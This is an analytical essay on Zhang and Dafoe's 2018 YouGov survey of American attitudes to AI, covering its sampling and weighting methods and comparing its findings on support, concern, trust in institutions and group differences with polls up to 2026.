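# Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 survey of American attitudes to AI, and how it has held up

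## How the survey was made

In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults online about artificial intelligence (AI) for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. The long questionnaire covered support for AI, the problems it might cause, the institutions that build and oversee it, and when machines might do almost all human work. The answers are now more than eight years old, which makes them useful for judging how much opinion has changed, provided one knows how they were collected.

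Zhang was then a PhD candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of the Center. The Future of Life Institute, which interviewed her about the report, listed her fields as American politics, international relations and experimental methods, and the questionnaire reflects the last of these. Dafoe directed the Center and was an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI. The Center was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied the political problems of "transformative AI", meaning systems whose long-run effects might rival those of the industrial revolution. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for the survey.

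Zhang and Dafoe argued that the public was worth polling even though few people had thought about AI. American public opinion had shaped policy on immigration, trade, foreign conflicts and climate change, and they expected it to shape AI policy too. Their second paper on the same data, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives the argument in more detail. Companies and governments had by then issued dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. These principles conflict with each other (accurate predictions with equal treatment, for example), so turning them into rules was likely to cause political disputes. Facial recognition already seemed to be one such dispute. Democrats opposed its use by the police much more than Republicans did, and several heavily Democratic cities and states had adopted or proposed moratoriums. Genetically modified food was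 a warning, since distrust of the companies and regulators behind it helps explain why so many people in rich countries rejected it.

### From 2,387 interviews to a national sample

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer online surveys. It interviewed 2,387 of them between 6 and 14 June. People who volunteer for surveys are not a cross-section of the country, so YouGov had to make this group more representative.

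YouGov first drew a random sample from the 2016 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, to represent the adult population. It then matched its own interviews to this on gender, age, race and education, keeping 2,000 respondents who resembled the people in the sample and discarding 387.

YouGov then weighted the respondents, counting some for more than others. It combined the 2,000 with the target sample and fitted a logistic regression to estimate, from age, gender, race, years of education and region, the probability that a person came from the target sample rather than the panel. A high probability (the "propensity score") meant that the 2,000 included too few people of that type. YouGov sorted everyone into ten bands by score and weighted the respondents so that each band counted for as much as it did in the target sample. Finally, it adjusted the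 weights so that the sample matched the 2016 presidential vote and the joint distribution of gender, age, race and education.

The word "joint" matters because, as Doug Rivers of YouGov explained in 2016, panels are especially short of minority members with little schooling. A pollster who corrects for race and education separately can get both totals right and still have minority respondents who are far more educated than the minority population.

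Weighting barely changed the headline results. Support for developing AI was 41.3 percent in the raw data and 40.9 percent after weighting. Either the matching had already corrected most of the imbalance in the sample, or the traits YouGov weighted on had little to do with opinions about AI after matching.

Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan on the Open Science Framework before they analysed the data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the significant ones. According to the later paper, which is a little more exact than the report, "nearly all" of its analysis was pre-registered, and the exception was a test of whether trust in institutions predicts support for AI. Zhang and Dafoe promised in the report to release the data and code within six months. Both are now public on the Harvard Dataverse, according to the web version of the report's appendix from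 the Center for the Governance of AI.

### What respondents saw

Zhang and Dafoe wanted to cover many topics with one sample rather than study a few in depth, and this shaped several of their design choices. They described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive".

Before asking respondents whether they supported AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined it as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", and said these systems can do so without explicit human instructions. Each respondent then saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14. The list included translation, spam filtering, diagnosing skin cancer, identifying people in photos and predicting what someone will buy online. None of the 14 mentions a weapon, a crime or a lost job. A less favorable list would probably have produced less support, but the survey didn't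 measure how much less, because no respondents saw one.

Respondents also read the definition of AI fairly late. The questionnaire opened with global risks, and the people who rated AI as one of them had seen only a one-line description of the harm, not a definition of AI. A minority of respondents had therefore just considered AI alongside terrorist attacks and food crises when they reached the question about support.

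To keep the survey short, Zhang and Dafoe gave each person only part of each long list:

| Topic | Items each person rated | Items on the list | Typical number of ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global risks | 5 | 15 | about 630 |
| AI governance challenges | 5 | 13 | about 770 |
| Institutions, trust to develop AI | 5 | 15 | about 670 |
| Institutions, trust to manage AI | 5 | 13 | about 770 |

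The survey used "governance challenge" to mean an AI problem, such as surveillance or cyber attacks, that companies and governments might have to manage. It randomly assigned challenges to each respondent, so the people who rated surveillance should resemble the people who rated hiring bias, and the average ratings can fairly be compared. Only about a third of the sample rated each challenge, which makes the averages less precise.

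The report's text gives the number of institutions as 15 in both trust questions, but the questionnaire lists only 13 in the one about managing AI. The correct number must be 13, because the ratings for those institutions add up to exactly 10,000, five for each of 2,000 people. The global risks were also drawn unevenly. An even draw would have given each risk about 667 ratings, but food crises got 1,073 and AI got 573, the fewest of all. Gaps that large do not arise by chance. The uneven draw makes the answers about AI less precise, but it need not bias them so long as the people who got that item were still a random selection.

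Zhang and Dafoe also varied the wording of some questions at random, which is the most reliable way to measure a question-wording effect (a difference in results caused by phrasing rather than opinion). They asked a third of respondents whether "AI and robots" require careful management, a third about AI alone, and a third about robots alone. Agreement ranged from 81.5 to 84.4 percent, so the choice of term hardly mattered. In a question on whether automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate, they randomized the time frame (10, 20 or 50 years, or none).

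Almost every question let respondents answer "don't know". The simple percentages count that answer as a separate category, so 10 percent of respondents are listed as not knowing whether they support AI. For means, medians and regressions, however, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "don't know" or missing answer with the weighted average of all the other answers, a form of imputation.

Filling gaps with the average doesn't change the average, but it makes opinion look more uniform than it is, because everyone who had no answer is counted as giving the average answer. A margin of error for a mean, if computed on the filled-in data, is too narrow by roughly the share of "don't knows", which is about a tenth for the likelihood of harm from AI and about a quarter for the question on jobs. The median can also change, which is how the survey's best-known figure, a 54 percent chance of human-level AI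 by 2028, could come from a scale whose nearest answers counted as 50 and 70.

### How precise the figures are

The simple 95 percent margin of error for a proportion p among n respondents is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when opinion splits evenly. For all 2,000 respondents, an even split gives 1.96 × √(0.25/2000), or about 2.2 percentage points either way. The same calculation gives about 4.1 points for the 573 people who rated AI as a global risk and 7 points for the 195 respondents with a computer science or engineering degree. A result for that last group could therefore differ from the national one by several points through sampling error alone.

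These margins of error are best cases, because unequal weights reduce the information in a sample. Pollsters express the loss as a "design effect", the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. With an illustrative design effect of 1.3, margins of 2.2 and 4.1 points would become 2.5 and 4.7.

The formula also assumes that respondents were selected at random, but members of an opt-in panel select themselves. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) notes that the margin of error of an opt-in survey has to rest on modelling assumptions instead. In a conference talk, Langer (2026) quoted the judgement of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, that reporting a margin of sampling error for such a sample "is misleading". Zhang and Dafoe report 95 percent margins throughout. These are a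 fair guide to the noise from having 573 people rather than 5,000, but they leave out any error that comes from who joins YouGov's panel.

### Opt-in panels against probability samples

The alternative is a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from the whole population. Pew, for example, picks home addresses at random and invites the residents by post to join its panel.

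Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports on a questionnaire given in 2021 to three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, with almost 30,000 respondents in all. It compares their answers with 28 known facts about the population, on matters such as voting and health. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of this error seems to come from "bogus respondents", who click through for the reward and tend to answer yes to everything. But the probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because civic-minded people are more likely to join.

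For *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), his comparison of recent American polls on AI, Max Roser of the website Our World in Data used five surveys based on probability samples and left out every opt-in poll. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, he cited one from December 2023 in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, 3 percent agreed.

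YouGov carried out that poll for *The Economist*, so the example bears directly on Zhang and Dafoe. But Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, argued against dismissing opt-in polls because of this example, and some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 15 percent of a group say yes to everything, the share Pew found among young adults in its opt-in samples. A view that 3 percent really hold will then appear to have about 18 percent support, and one that 80 percent hold will appear to have 83 percent. Bogus answers badly distort estimates of rare opinions but have little effect on estimates of common ones, and most of Zhang and Dafoe's main results concern common opinions. Small figures, such as the 12 percent who expected human-level AI to be extremely bad, and the results for young people call for more caution.

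YouGov also has a better record than most of its competitors. In 2016 Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues, in *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*, tested nine opt-in samples and found that YouGov's beat the other eight and Pew's own panel. They attributed this to adjustments for things like political ideology, political interest and internet use, though they could not test the explanation. The 2018 survey used fewer variables, with four demographic traits for the matching, then region and past vote in the weighting.

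Matching can give a sample the right number of women over 60 without a degree, but the ones who joined an online panel may still think differently from the ones who never would. It works only if, within each such group, joining the panel is unrelated to the opinion in question. Rivers himself has long said that balancing a sample on a few demographics does not remove the bias, and Pew's 2018 tests support this. Adjusting for demographics alone cut the average error of opt-in samples from 8.4 points to 7.6, and the best method only cut it to 6. OPRE (2024), a US government brief, points out that people without internet access have no chance of being in the panel, whatever the weights.

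People who are at ease with computers are probably more likely both to join an online panel and to favour AI, so the survey may overstate support. Some 36 percent of respondents had a background in computer science or programming, and 58 percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 31 percent of the rest. If the true share with such a background were 26 percent, a fairly serious imbalance, overall support would drop from 41 to about 38 percent, which would not turn support into opposition.

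The survey was done with some care compared with the rest of the field. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, looked at how 112 studies of opinion on AI had found their respondents. Only 18 percent used probability samples, and 43 percent used online samples with no quotas or adjustments.

The change of method still matters when comparing the 2018 figures with Pew's. A gap of five or six points could come from the difference in panels alone, before any difference in wording, but a gap of 20 points is hard to explain that way. No official statistics exist on what Americans think of AI, so nobody can check either pollster's results the way Pew checked answers about voting and health. For change over time, questions repeated on one panel, such as those Pew has asked since 2021, are more reliable evidence than a comparison of Zhang and Dafoe's numbers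 with Pew's.

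## Support for AI and concern about it, 2018 to 2026

Zhang and Dafoe found that 41 percent of Americans supported developing AI in 2018 and 22 percent opposed it, with the rest neutral or unsure. Only 13 percent supported it strongly, and 9 percent opposed it strongly. Nearly all polls in 2026 find more negative answers than positive ones. Opinion has become more negative, but some of the apparent collapse in support comes from pollsters asking different questions.

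### Opinion in 2018

Even in 2018, support depended on the kind of AI people were asked about. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. Among respondents, 31 percent supported developing it and 27 percent opposed it. On a scale from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average answer was about 0.25 for AI and about zero for HLMI.

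More people expected HLMI to be bad for humanity in the long run than expected it to be good. About 22 percent chose "on balance bad" and 12 percent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, while 21 percent chose "on balance good" and 5 percent chose "extremely good". Since 34 percent expected harm and only 27 percent opposed developing HLMI, at least 7 percent expected harm but did not oppose its development.

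Zhang and Dafoe compared these answers with a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. On average, the researchers surveyed gave an extremely good outcome a 27 percent chance and an extremely bad one 9 percent. They look more optimistic than the public, but their 9 percent isn't directly comparable with the public's 12 percent, because the researchers gave each outcome a probability, while members of the public picked only one outcome. If every American had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9 percent, probably almost nobody would have picked it.

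The survey opened with 15 global risks, taken from a World Economic Forum report, each of which could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated how likely each was within ten years and how bad it would be. AI ranked near the bottom on both. Averaging the published answers gives it a likelihood of 44 percent, level with synthetic biology and below the spread of infectious disease (about 50 percent) and natural disasters (about 70 percent). Its average impact was 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, a little above "moderate", while weapons of mass destruction scored about 3.

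The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Taken literally, the answers imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within a decade, and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had clustered around the middle option. Respondents also disagreed about AI's impact more than the average suggests. About 15 percent thought it would be catastrophic, the same share as for a global recession, but 22 percent thought it would be minimal or minor, compared with 9 percent for a recession.

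AI ranked low even though 12 percent feared something close to extinction. Zhang and Dafoe's explanation was that people may have expected the worst effects of advanced AI to come more than ten years later.

Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked eight times whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". Zhang and Dafoe asked the same question about "automation and AI". More people disagreed than agreed, and the share who disagreed was similar to that in the older surveys. But the share who agreed was 12 percentage points lower than in 2003, and the share who answered "don't know" was 18 points higher.

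So there were fewer optimists, but no matching rise in pessimists. Zhang and Dafoe suggested three possible reasons: AI covers more of the economy than factory automation does, online surveys may produce more "don't knows" than the NSF's telephone surveys, or people had really become less sure. Respondents' answers about the next ten years and the next 50 did not differ significantly. If anything, the question understated their pessimism, because people tend to agree with the statements in a survey, and this one was optimistic.

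### What happened when pollsters repeated a question

Of all the items in the 2018 survey, the statement that AI "requires careful management" has been repeated most closely. YouGov put it to 4,000 American adults in January and February 2023 for a team that again included Zhang and Dafoe. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues reported in *Preliminary Survey Results* that agreement had risen from 83 percent in 2018 to 91 percent, and the share who "totally agree" from 52 to 71 percent.

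Their 2018 figures combine all three versions of the statement (AI, robots, and both together), while the 2023 survey used only the one about AI. For that version alone, the share who agreed rose from 84 to 91 percent, and the share who totally agreed rose from 54 to 71 percent. The 2018 figures for that version come from 667 people, with a margin of error of about three points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either rise. The surveys also differed in two smaller ways. The published 2023 definition of AI lacks the list of everyday uses that respondents saw in 2018, and the 2023 analysis excluded people who failed both attention checks. Inattentive people may well choose "don't know" more often, so excluding them could explain part of the six-point fall in that answer, but it could hardly explain the 17-point rise in "totally agree".

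Dreksler and colleagues warn that a statement like this "invites consent from respondents". This inflates agreement in both years, so they put more weight on the change. But the change is weak evidence about support for AI, because an enthusiast can totally agree that a powerful technology needs careful management.

The 2023 sample also included 775 people from the 2018 survey. Their answers can show whether individuals changed their minds, whereas two separate samples may differ partly because they contain different people. Dreksler and colleagues gave only the combined results in April 2023 and promised to include the comparison in a fuller report.

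For the years since then, the best evidence is a question that Pew Research Center has asked annually since 2021, about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the whole series, in percent:

| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
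| Both equally | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| Mainly excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Almost all of the change came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reached a mass audience. The figures have barely moved since then, although AI has become far more capable and far more people use it. Pew's question was slightly different in 2021. Roser notes that it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. These harmless examples may have made the 2021 answers slightly more positive, but they don't affect the plateau after 2023.

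Worry about extinction has been fairly flat too, at least until recently. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all. YouGov found a total of 43 percent that November. The total was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June (YouGov 2025), then 45 percent in a poll of 1,099 adult citizens at the start of April 2026 (YouGov, *AI*, 2026). The recent polls have margins of error of about four points, so the dip in early 2025 may be partly noise.

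Concern may have grown since. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, found that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while 44 percent of conservatives were, down from 45. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, the increase among them alone would raise the national figure by about five points.

Answers to other YouGov questions changed at other times. The share expecting AI to be bad for society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, a period in which Pew's figures hardly changed, and was 46 percent in April 2026. In the April survey, 64 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and only 7 percent thought it would increase the number. People are much less worried about their own work. The share of workers worried about losing their job, hours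 or pay to AI was 35 percent in July 2023 and 36 percent in April 2026.

### How much of the change is wording

Answers to the repeated questions show a real shift, but a smaller one than the drop from 41 percent in support in 2018 to 9 percent "more excited than concerned" in 2026 suggests. Zhang and Dafoe's data show how much the choice of question matters. The same 2,000 people favoured developing AI by 19 points but expected HLMI to be bad rather than good by 8 points, a difference of 27 points. A Monmouth University poll had already found a negative balance of opinion in 2015, three years before most respondents with an opinion told Zhang and Dafoe that they supported AI.

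Answer options also affect the results. Roser compares five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied widely. In Pew's survey, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. In Quinnipiac's, 55 percent expected more harm than good and 34 percent expected the reverse, a ratio well under two to one. The share of negative answers was about the same in both surveys. The most likely reason for the different ratios is that Pew offers a middle answer, which 37 percent of its respondents chose.

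Zhang and Dafoe cite an older question with no middle answer, which allows a fairer comparison. In a 2018 poll by Northeastern University and Gallup, 77 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years, and 23 percent expected a negative one. Quinnipiac's 34 percent, from a question about day-to-day life, is 43 points below that 77 percent. The questions differ, and only the 2018 one has a time frame, but I doubt the wording explains most of a gap that large.

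Support for developing AI, which Zhang and Dafoe measured, is also different from mood. The nearest recent match to their question is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll in which Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Someone with those views could tell Pew they were "more concerned than excited" and still "somewhat support" developing AI. Support has therefore probably fallen by less than the mood polls suggest, but measuring the change would require asking the original question again, with the same definition and list of uses.

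Wording has an even larger effect on answers about extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 percent of them very concerned. YouGov's figure five months earlier was 45 percent. Opinion may have changed in those five months, but Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end", and it is easier to be concerned about.

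Concern is also hard to interpret, since people may be concerned because they think extinction is likely or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters about how likely extinction is. About 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race. About 41 percent were concerned, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI a month or so later, even though AI is only one technology among many. The difference is within sampling error, but the result suggests that many people are expressing general unease.

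AI's rank among other dangers may have changed less than these percentages suggest. In April 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did, which is consistent with AI's modest ranking in 2018.

### Which groups changed

Americans' views on AI differed by gender, education and income in 2018, and they still do. The table shows support for developing AI in 2018, from Zhang and Dafoe, alongside expectations of AI's effect on society in April 2026, from YouGov. The surveys asked different questions, so only the gaps between groups are comparable, not the levels.

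| Group | Supported developing AI, 2018 | Expected a positive effect, 2026 | Expected a negative effect, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 39% | 40% |
| Women | 35% | 23% | 50% |
| College degree | 57% | 42% | 40% |
| No degree (2018: high school or less) | 29% | 25% | 48% |
| Income above $100,000 | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| Income below $50,000 (2018: below $30,000) | 33% | 24% | 47% |

Zhang and Dafoe thought that people whose jobs were more exposed to automation might be less keen on AI. They cited an OECD analysis that found higher risks for women, people with little education and low earners. The gender and income gaps also appeared in support for high-level machine intelligence, which 39 percent of men but only 25 percent of women supported. They pointed out that the gender gap contradicts the claim that mainly men worry about advanced AI.

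The age pattern seems to have reversed. In 2018, adults under 38 were more supportive of AI than Gen Xers and Baby Boomers, even after Zhang and Dafoe controlled for education, income and other traits. In June 2026, McClain (2026) reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that young adults had also grown more pessimistic about AI in medicine since 2022. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI and jobs.

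YouGov's April poll shows no such reversal. Among people under 30, 30 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 44 percent a negative one, almost the same as among people over 65. Of the younger group, 22 percent called themselves excited, compared with 5 percent of the older group. Pew's results are probably more reliable here, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and such panels are least accurate with young adults.

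The reversal doesn't necessarily mean that many people changed their minds. People in Pew's usual youngest group, aged 18 to 29 in 2026, were between 10 and 21 when Zhang and Dafoe did their survey, so most were too young to take part. The supportive under-38s of 2018 are now between about 26 and 45. In YouGov's April poll, 30-to-44-year-olds were the most favourable age group, with 37 percent expecting a positive effect and 41 percent a negative one. The samples are small, but they are consistent with a warier generation having reached adulthood after a relatively friendly one.

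Party differences have reversed more clearly. In 2018 Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans with similar characteristics did, though they were not more supportive of developing HLMI. By 2026, as Roser reports from Pew's data, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap is wider on risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats call the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29 percent of Republicans. This may be because a Republican has been president since January 2025 and partisans often worry less when their own side is in charge, but these polls do not test that explanation. Only around one in ten Democrats and one in ten Republicans told Pew that they were more excited than concerned.

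## Which AI problems mattered, and whom Americans trusted

Most Americans agreed in 2018 that AI requires careful management. Zhang and Dafoe also asked which problems needed managing and which institutions people trusted to manage them. Respondents rated every problem important but trusted few institutions to act in the public's interest.

### How people rated 13 problems

The 13 "governance challenges" ranged from biased hiring software to the failure of critical systems. Each respondent read short descriptions of five. For each one, they estimated the chance that it would affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. They then rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). The table gives the averages.

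| Problem | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Unemployment from automation | 62% | 65% | 2.50 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
| Accuracy of disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
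| US-China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |

The average importance ratings for all 13 problems fall between "somewhat important" (2) and "very important" (3). Surveillance, fake content, privacy and cyber attacks ranked highest overall, mainly because people thought them likely. On importance alone, autonomous weapons came third and fake content was in the middle of the list. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering the four leading problems widely at the time.

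The importance ratings are a poor guide to priorities. The highest and lowest averages differ by only 0.15 points, and each average has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so most of the order in between could be noise. Respondents also didn't have to choose among problems, since each could rate all five they were given as very important.

Ratings varied more between people than between problems. On hiring bias, for example, people aged 73 or over gave ratings 0.44 points higher than otherwise similar people under 38. Respondents with a computer science or engineering degree gave ratings 0.35 points lower than those without one. Zhang and Dafoe suggested these differences could help explain why younger people and those with technical degrees were keener on developing AI.

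Oddly, respondents rated critical systems failure as less important than value alignment, even though its description mentioned accidents that could kill "10 percent or more of all humans". The description of value alignment mentioned only AI systems that might act against their users' values, for instance by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe's explanation is that people rate problems as less important when they think them unlikely. The other ratings give this some support. Across the 13 problems, the correlation between average importance and average likelihood is about 0.4 for the United States and 0.5 for the world. Autonomous weapons are the main exception, as people thought them unlikely to affect many Americans but important to manage.

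But 55 percent is not a low probability for an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Respondents may have been thinking of smaller failures, since the description also mentioned power grids, highways and hospital networks. In that case, the low rating shows little about how much people worry about an AI catastrophe.

### Whom people trusted

Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various institutions "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, "to manage the development and use of AI" in those interests. The lists of institutions for the two questions partly overlapped. In the table, "trust" combines "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence, and "distrust" combines "not too much" and "no confidence". Nearly all the remaining respondents answered "I don't know".

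| Institution | Develop: trust | Develop: distrust | Manage: trust | Manage: distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| US military | 49% | 38% | not asked | not asked |
| Tech companies in general | 44% | 43% | 42% | 45% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 37% | not asked | not asked |
| Google | 39% | 47% | 33% | 53% |
| Partnership on AI | not asked | not asked | 39% | 42% |
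| US civilian or federal government | 30% | 57% | 27% | 60% |
| United Nations | not asked | not asked | 29% | 58% |
| Facebook | 19% | 68% | 21% | 65% |

Americans trusted university researchers and the military most to develop AI. They trusted tech companies most to manage it, well ahead of the federal government. (Zhang and Dafoe's text gives 41 percent for tech companies and 26 percent for the federal government, each a point lower than their tables imply.) The Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups, was not far behind the tech companies.

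No institution had the trust of a clear majority, but low trust did not always mean distrust. Slightly more people trusted OpenAI than distrusted it, and 23 percent didn't know. By contrast, most people had an opinion of the federal government, and it was generally negative.

Facebook came last on both questions. The survey took place two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data on Facebook users had leaked to a political consultancy. The scandal can't fully explain the result, because Facebook had already scored much lower than other institutions in a July 2017 pilot survey, which Zhang and Dafoe reported in their 2020 conference paper.

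Pollsters can't measure a trend just by repeating the OpenAI question. Zhang and Dafoe listed OpenAI as an example of "a non-profit AI research organization", and respondents who moved the mouse over its name read that it sought to develop safe AI. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it was becoming a "capped-profit" company. The 40 percent therefore measures trust in a small research charity that many respondents had probably never heard of.

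Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI, although distrust of institutions had been linked to lower support for genetically modified food. However, their published regressions use trust in universities, non-profits and similar bodies as the baseline for the other types of institution, so they don't directly show whether people who are more trusting in general also support AI more.

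### How AI researchers' trust differed

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) put similar questions to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. The team asked respondents to suppose that each organisation was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to say how much they trusted it to act in the public's interest.

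The public and researchers disagreed most about the military. On a scale from 0 to 3, the public rated its trust in the US military to develop AI at 1.56 on average, while researchers working in the United States rated theirs at 0.73. Researchers trusted the United Nations much more (1.74) than the public did (1.06). They gave their highest ratings, above 2, to scientific associations and to intergovernmental research bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN. Both groups trusted Facebook less than any other American tech company.

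Nationality may explain part of the gap over the United Nations, because the researchers came from many countries and the public sample was entirely American. It can't explain as much of the gap over the military, because that comparison covers only researchers working in the United States. Many researchers also objected to military work itself, and 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons.

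Researchers and the public also disagreed about some of the 13 problems. Researchers ranked critical systems failure among their top five, while the public ranked it last. Researchers rated US-China competition 1.77 out of 3, and the public rated it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspected that wording played a part, because researchers might believe the risks are real but doubt that companies and governments can "carefully manage" them.

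### What a warning about an arms race changed

Zhang and Dafoe tested whether arguments could change opinions about military AI. All respondents read that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. A control group of about 500 read nothing more, and three other groups of similar size each read a further text:

- The nationalist text argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
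- The war-risk text warned that racing could cause catastrophic accidents, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The "common humanity" text gave the same warning about accidents but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be a disaster or, if well managed, good for the world.

Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. In the control group, 49 percent agreed with the first and 48 percent with the second. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two, and the correlation between the answers was close to zero.

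Only the war-risk text had a statistically significant effect, and only on investment. Among those who read it, 46 percent agreed and 20 percent disagreed, compared with 49 percent and 14 percent in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. The figure matches the relative fall in the average answer, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from -2 to 2. That percentage means little because it depends on where the scale puts zero. If the same answers had been numbered from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, which is less than 5 percent.

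Even this small effect may be partly luck. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 26 percent. The "common humanity" text also gave the same warning about accidents but left support for investment at 50 percent, which is another reason for doubt.

### Trust since 2018

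Two years later, Calice, Bao and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked a similar trust question for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They surveyed 2,700 adults from YouGov's panel in February and March 2020 and asked how much people trusted various groups "to keep society's best interest in mind" during the development of AI. University scientists again came first, with 23 percent trusting them "mostly" or "very much", compared with 9.5 percent for Facebook and 8.5 percent for Congress.

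The apparent fall in trust in university scientists, from 50 to 23 percent in under two years, comes from a difference in the answer scales. The Wisconsin scale had a middle answer, "somewhat trust", which 39 percent chose. The negative answers are easier to compare, and they hardly changed. Distrust of university researchers was 35 percent in 2018 and 38 percent in 2020, while distrust of Facebook went from 68 percent to about 70.

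The Wisconsin series is less useful after that. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults from a different company's panel for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their closest question was about the technology rather than the institutions behind it. Twenty-nine percent agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest, and 42 percent disagreed.

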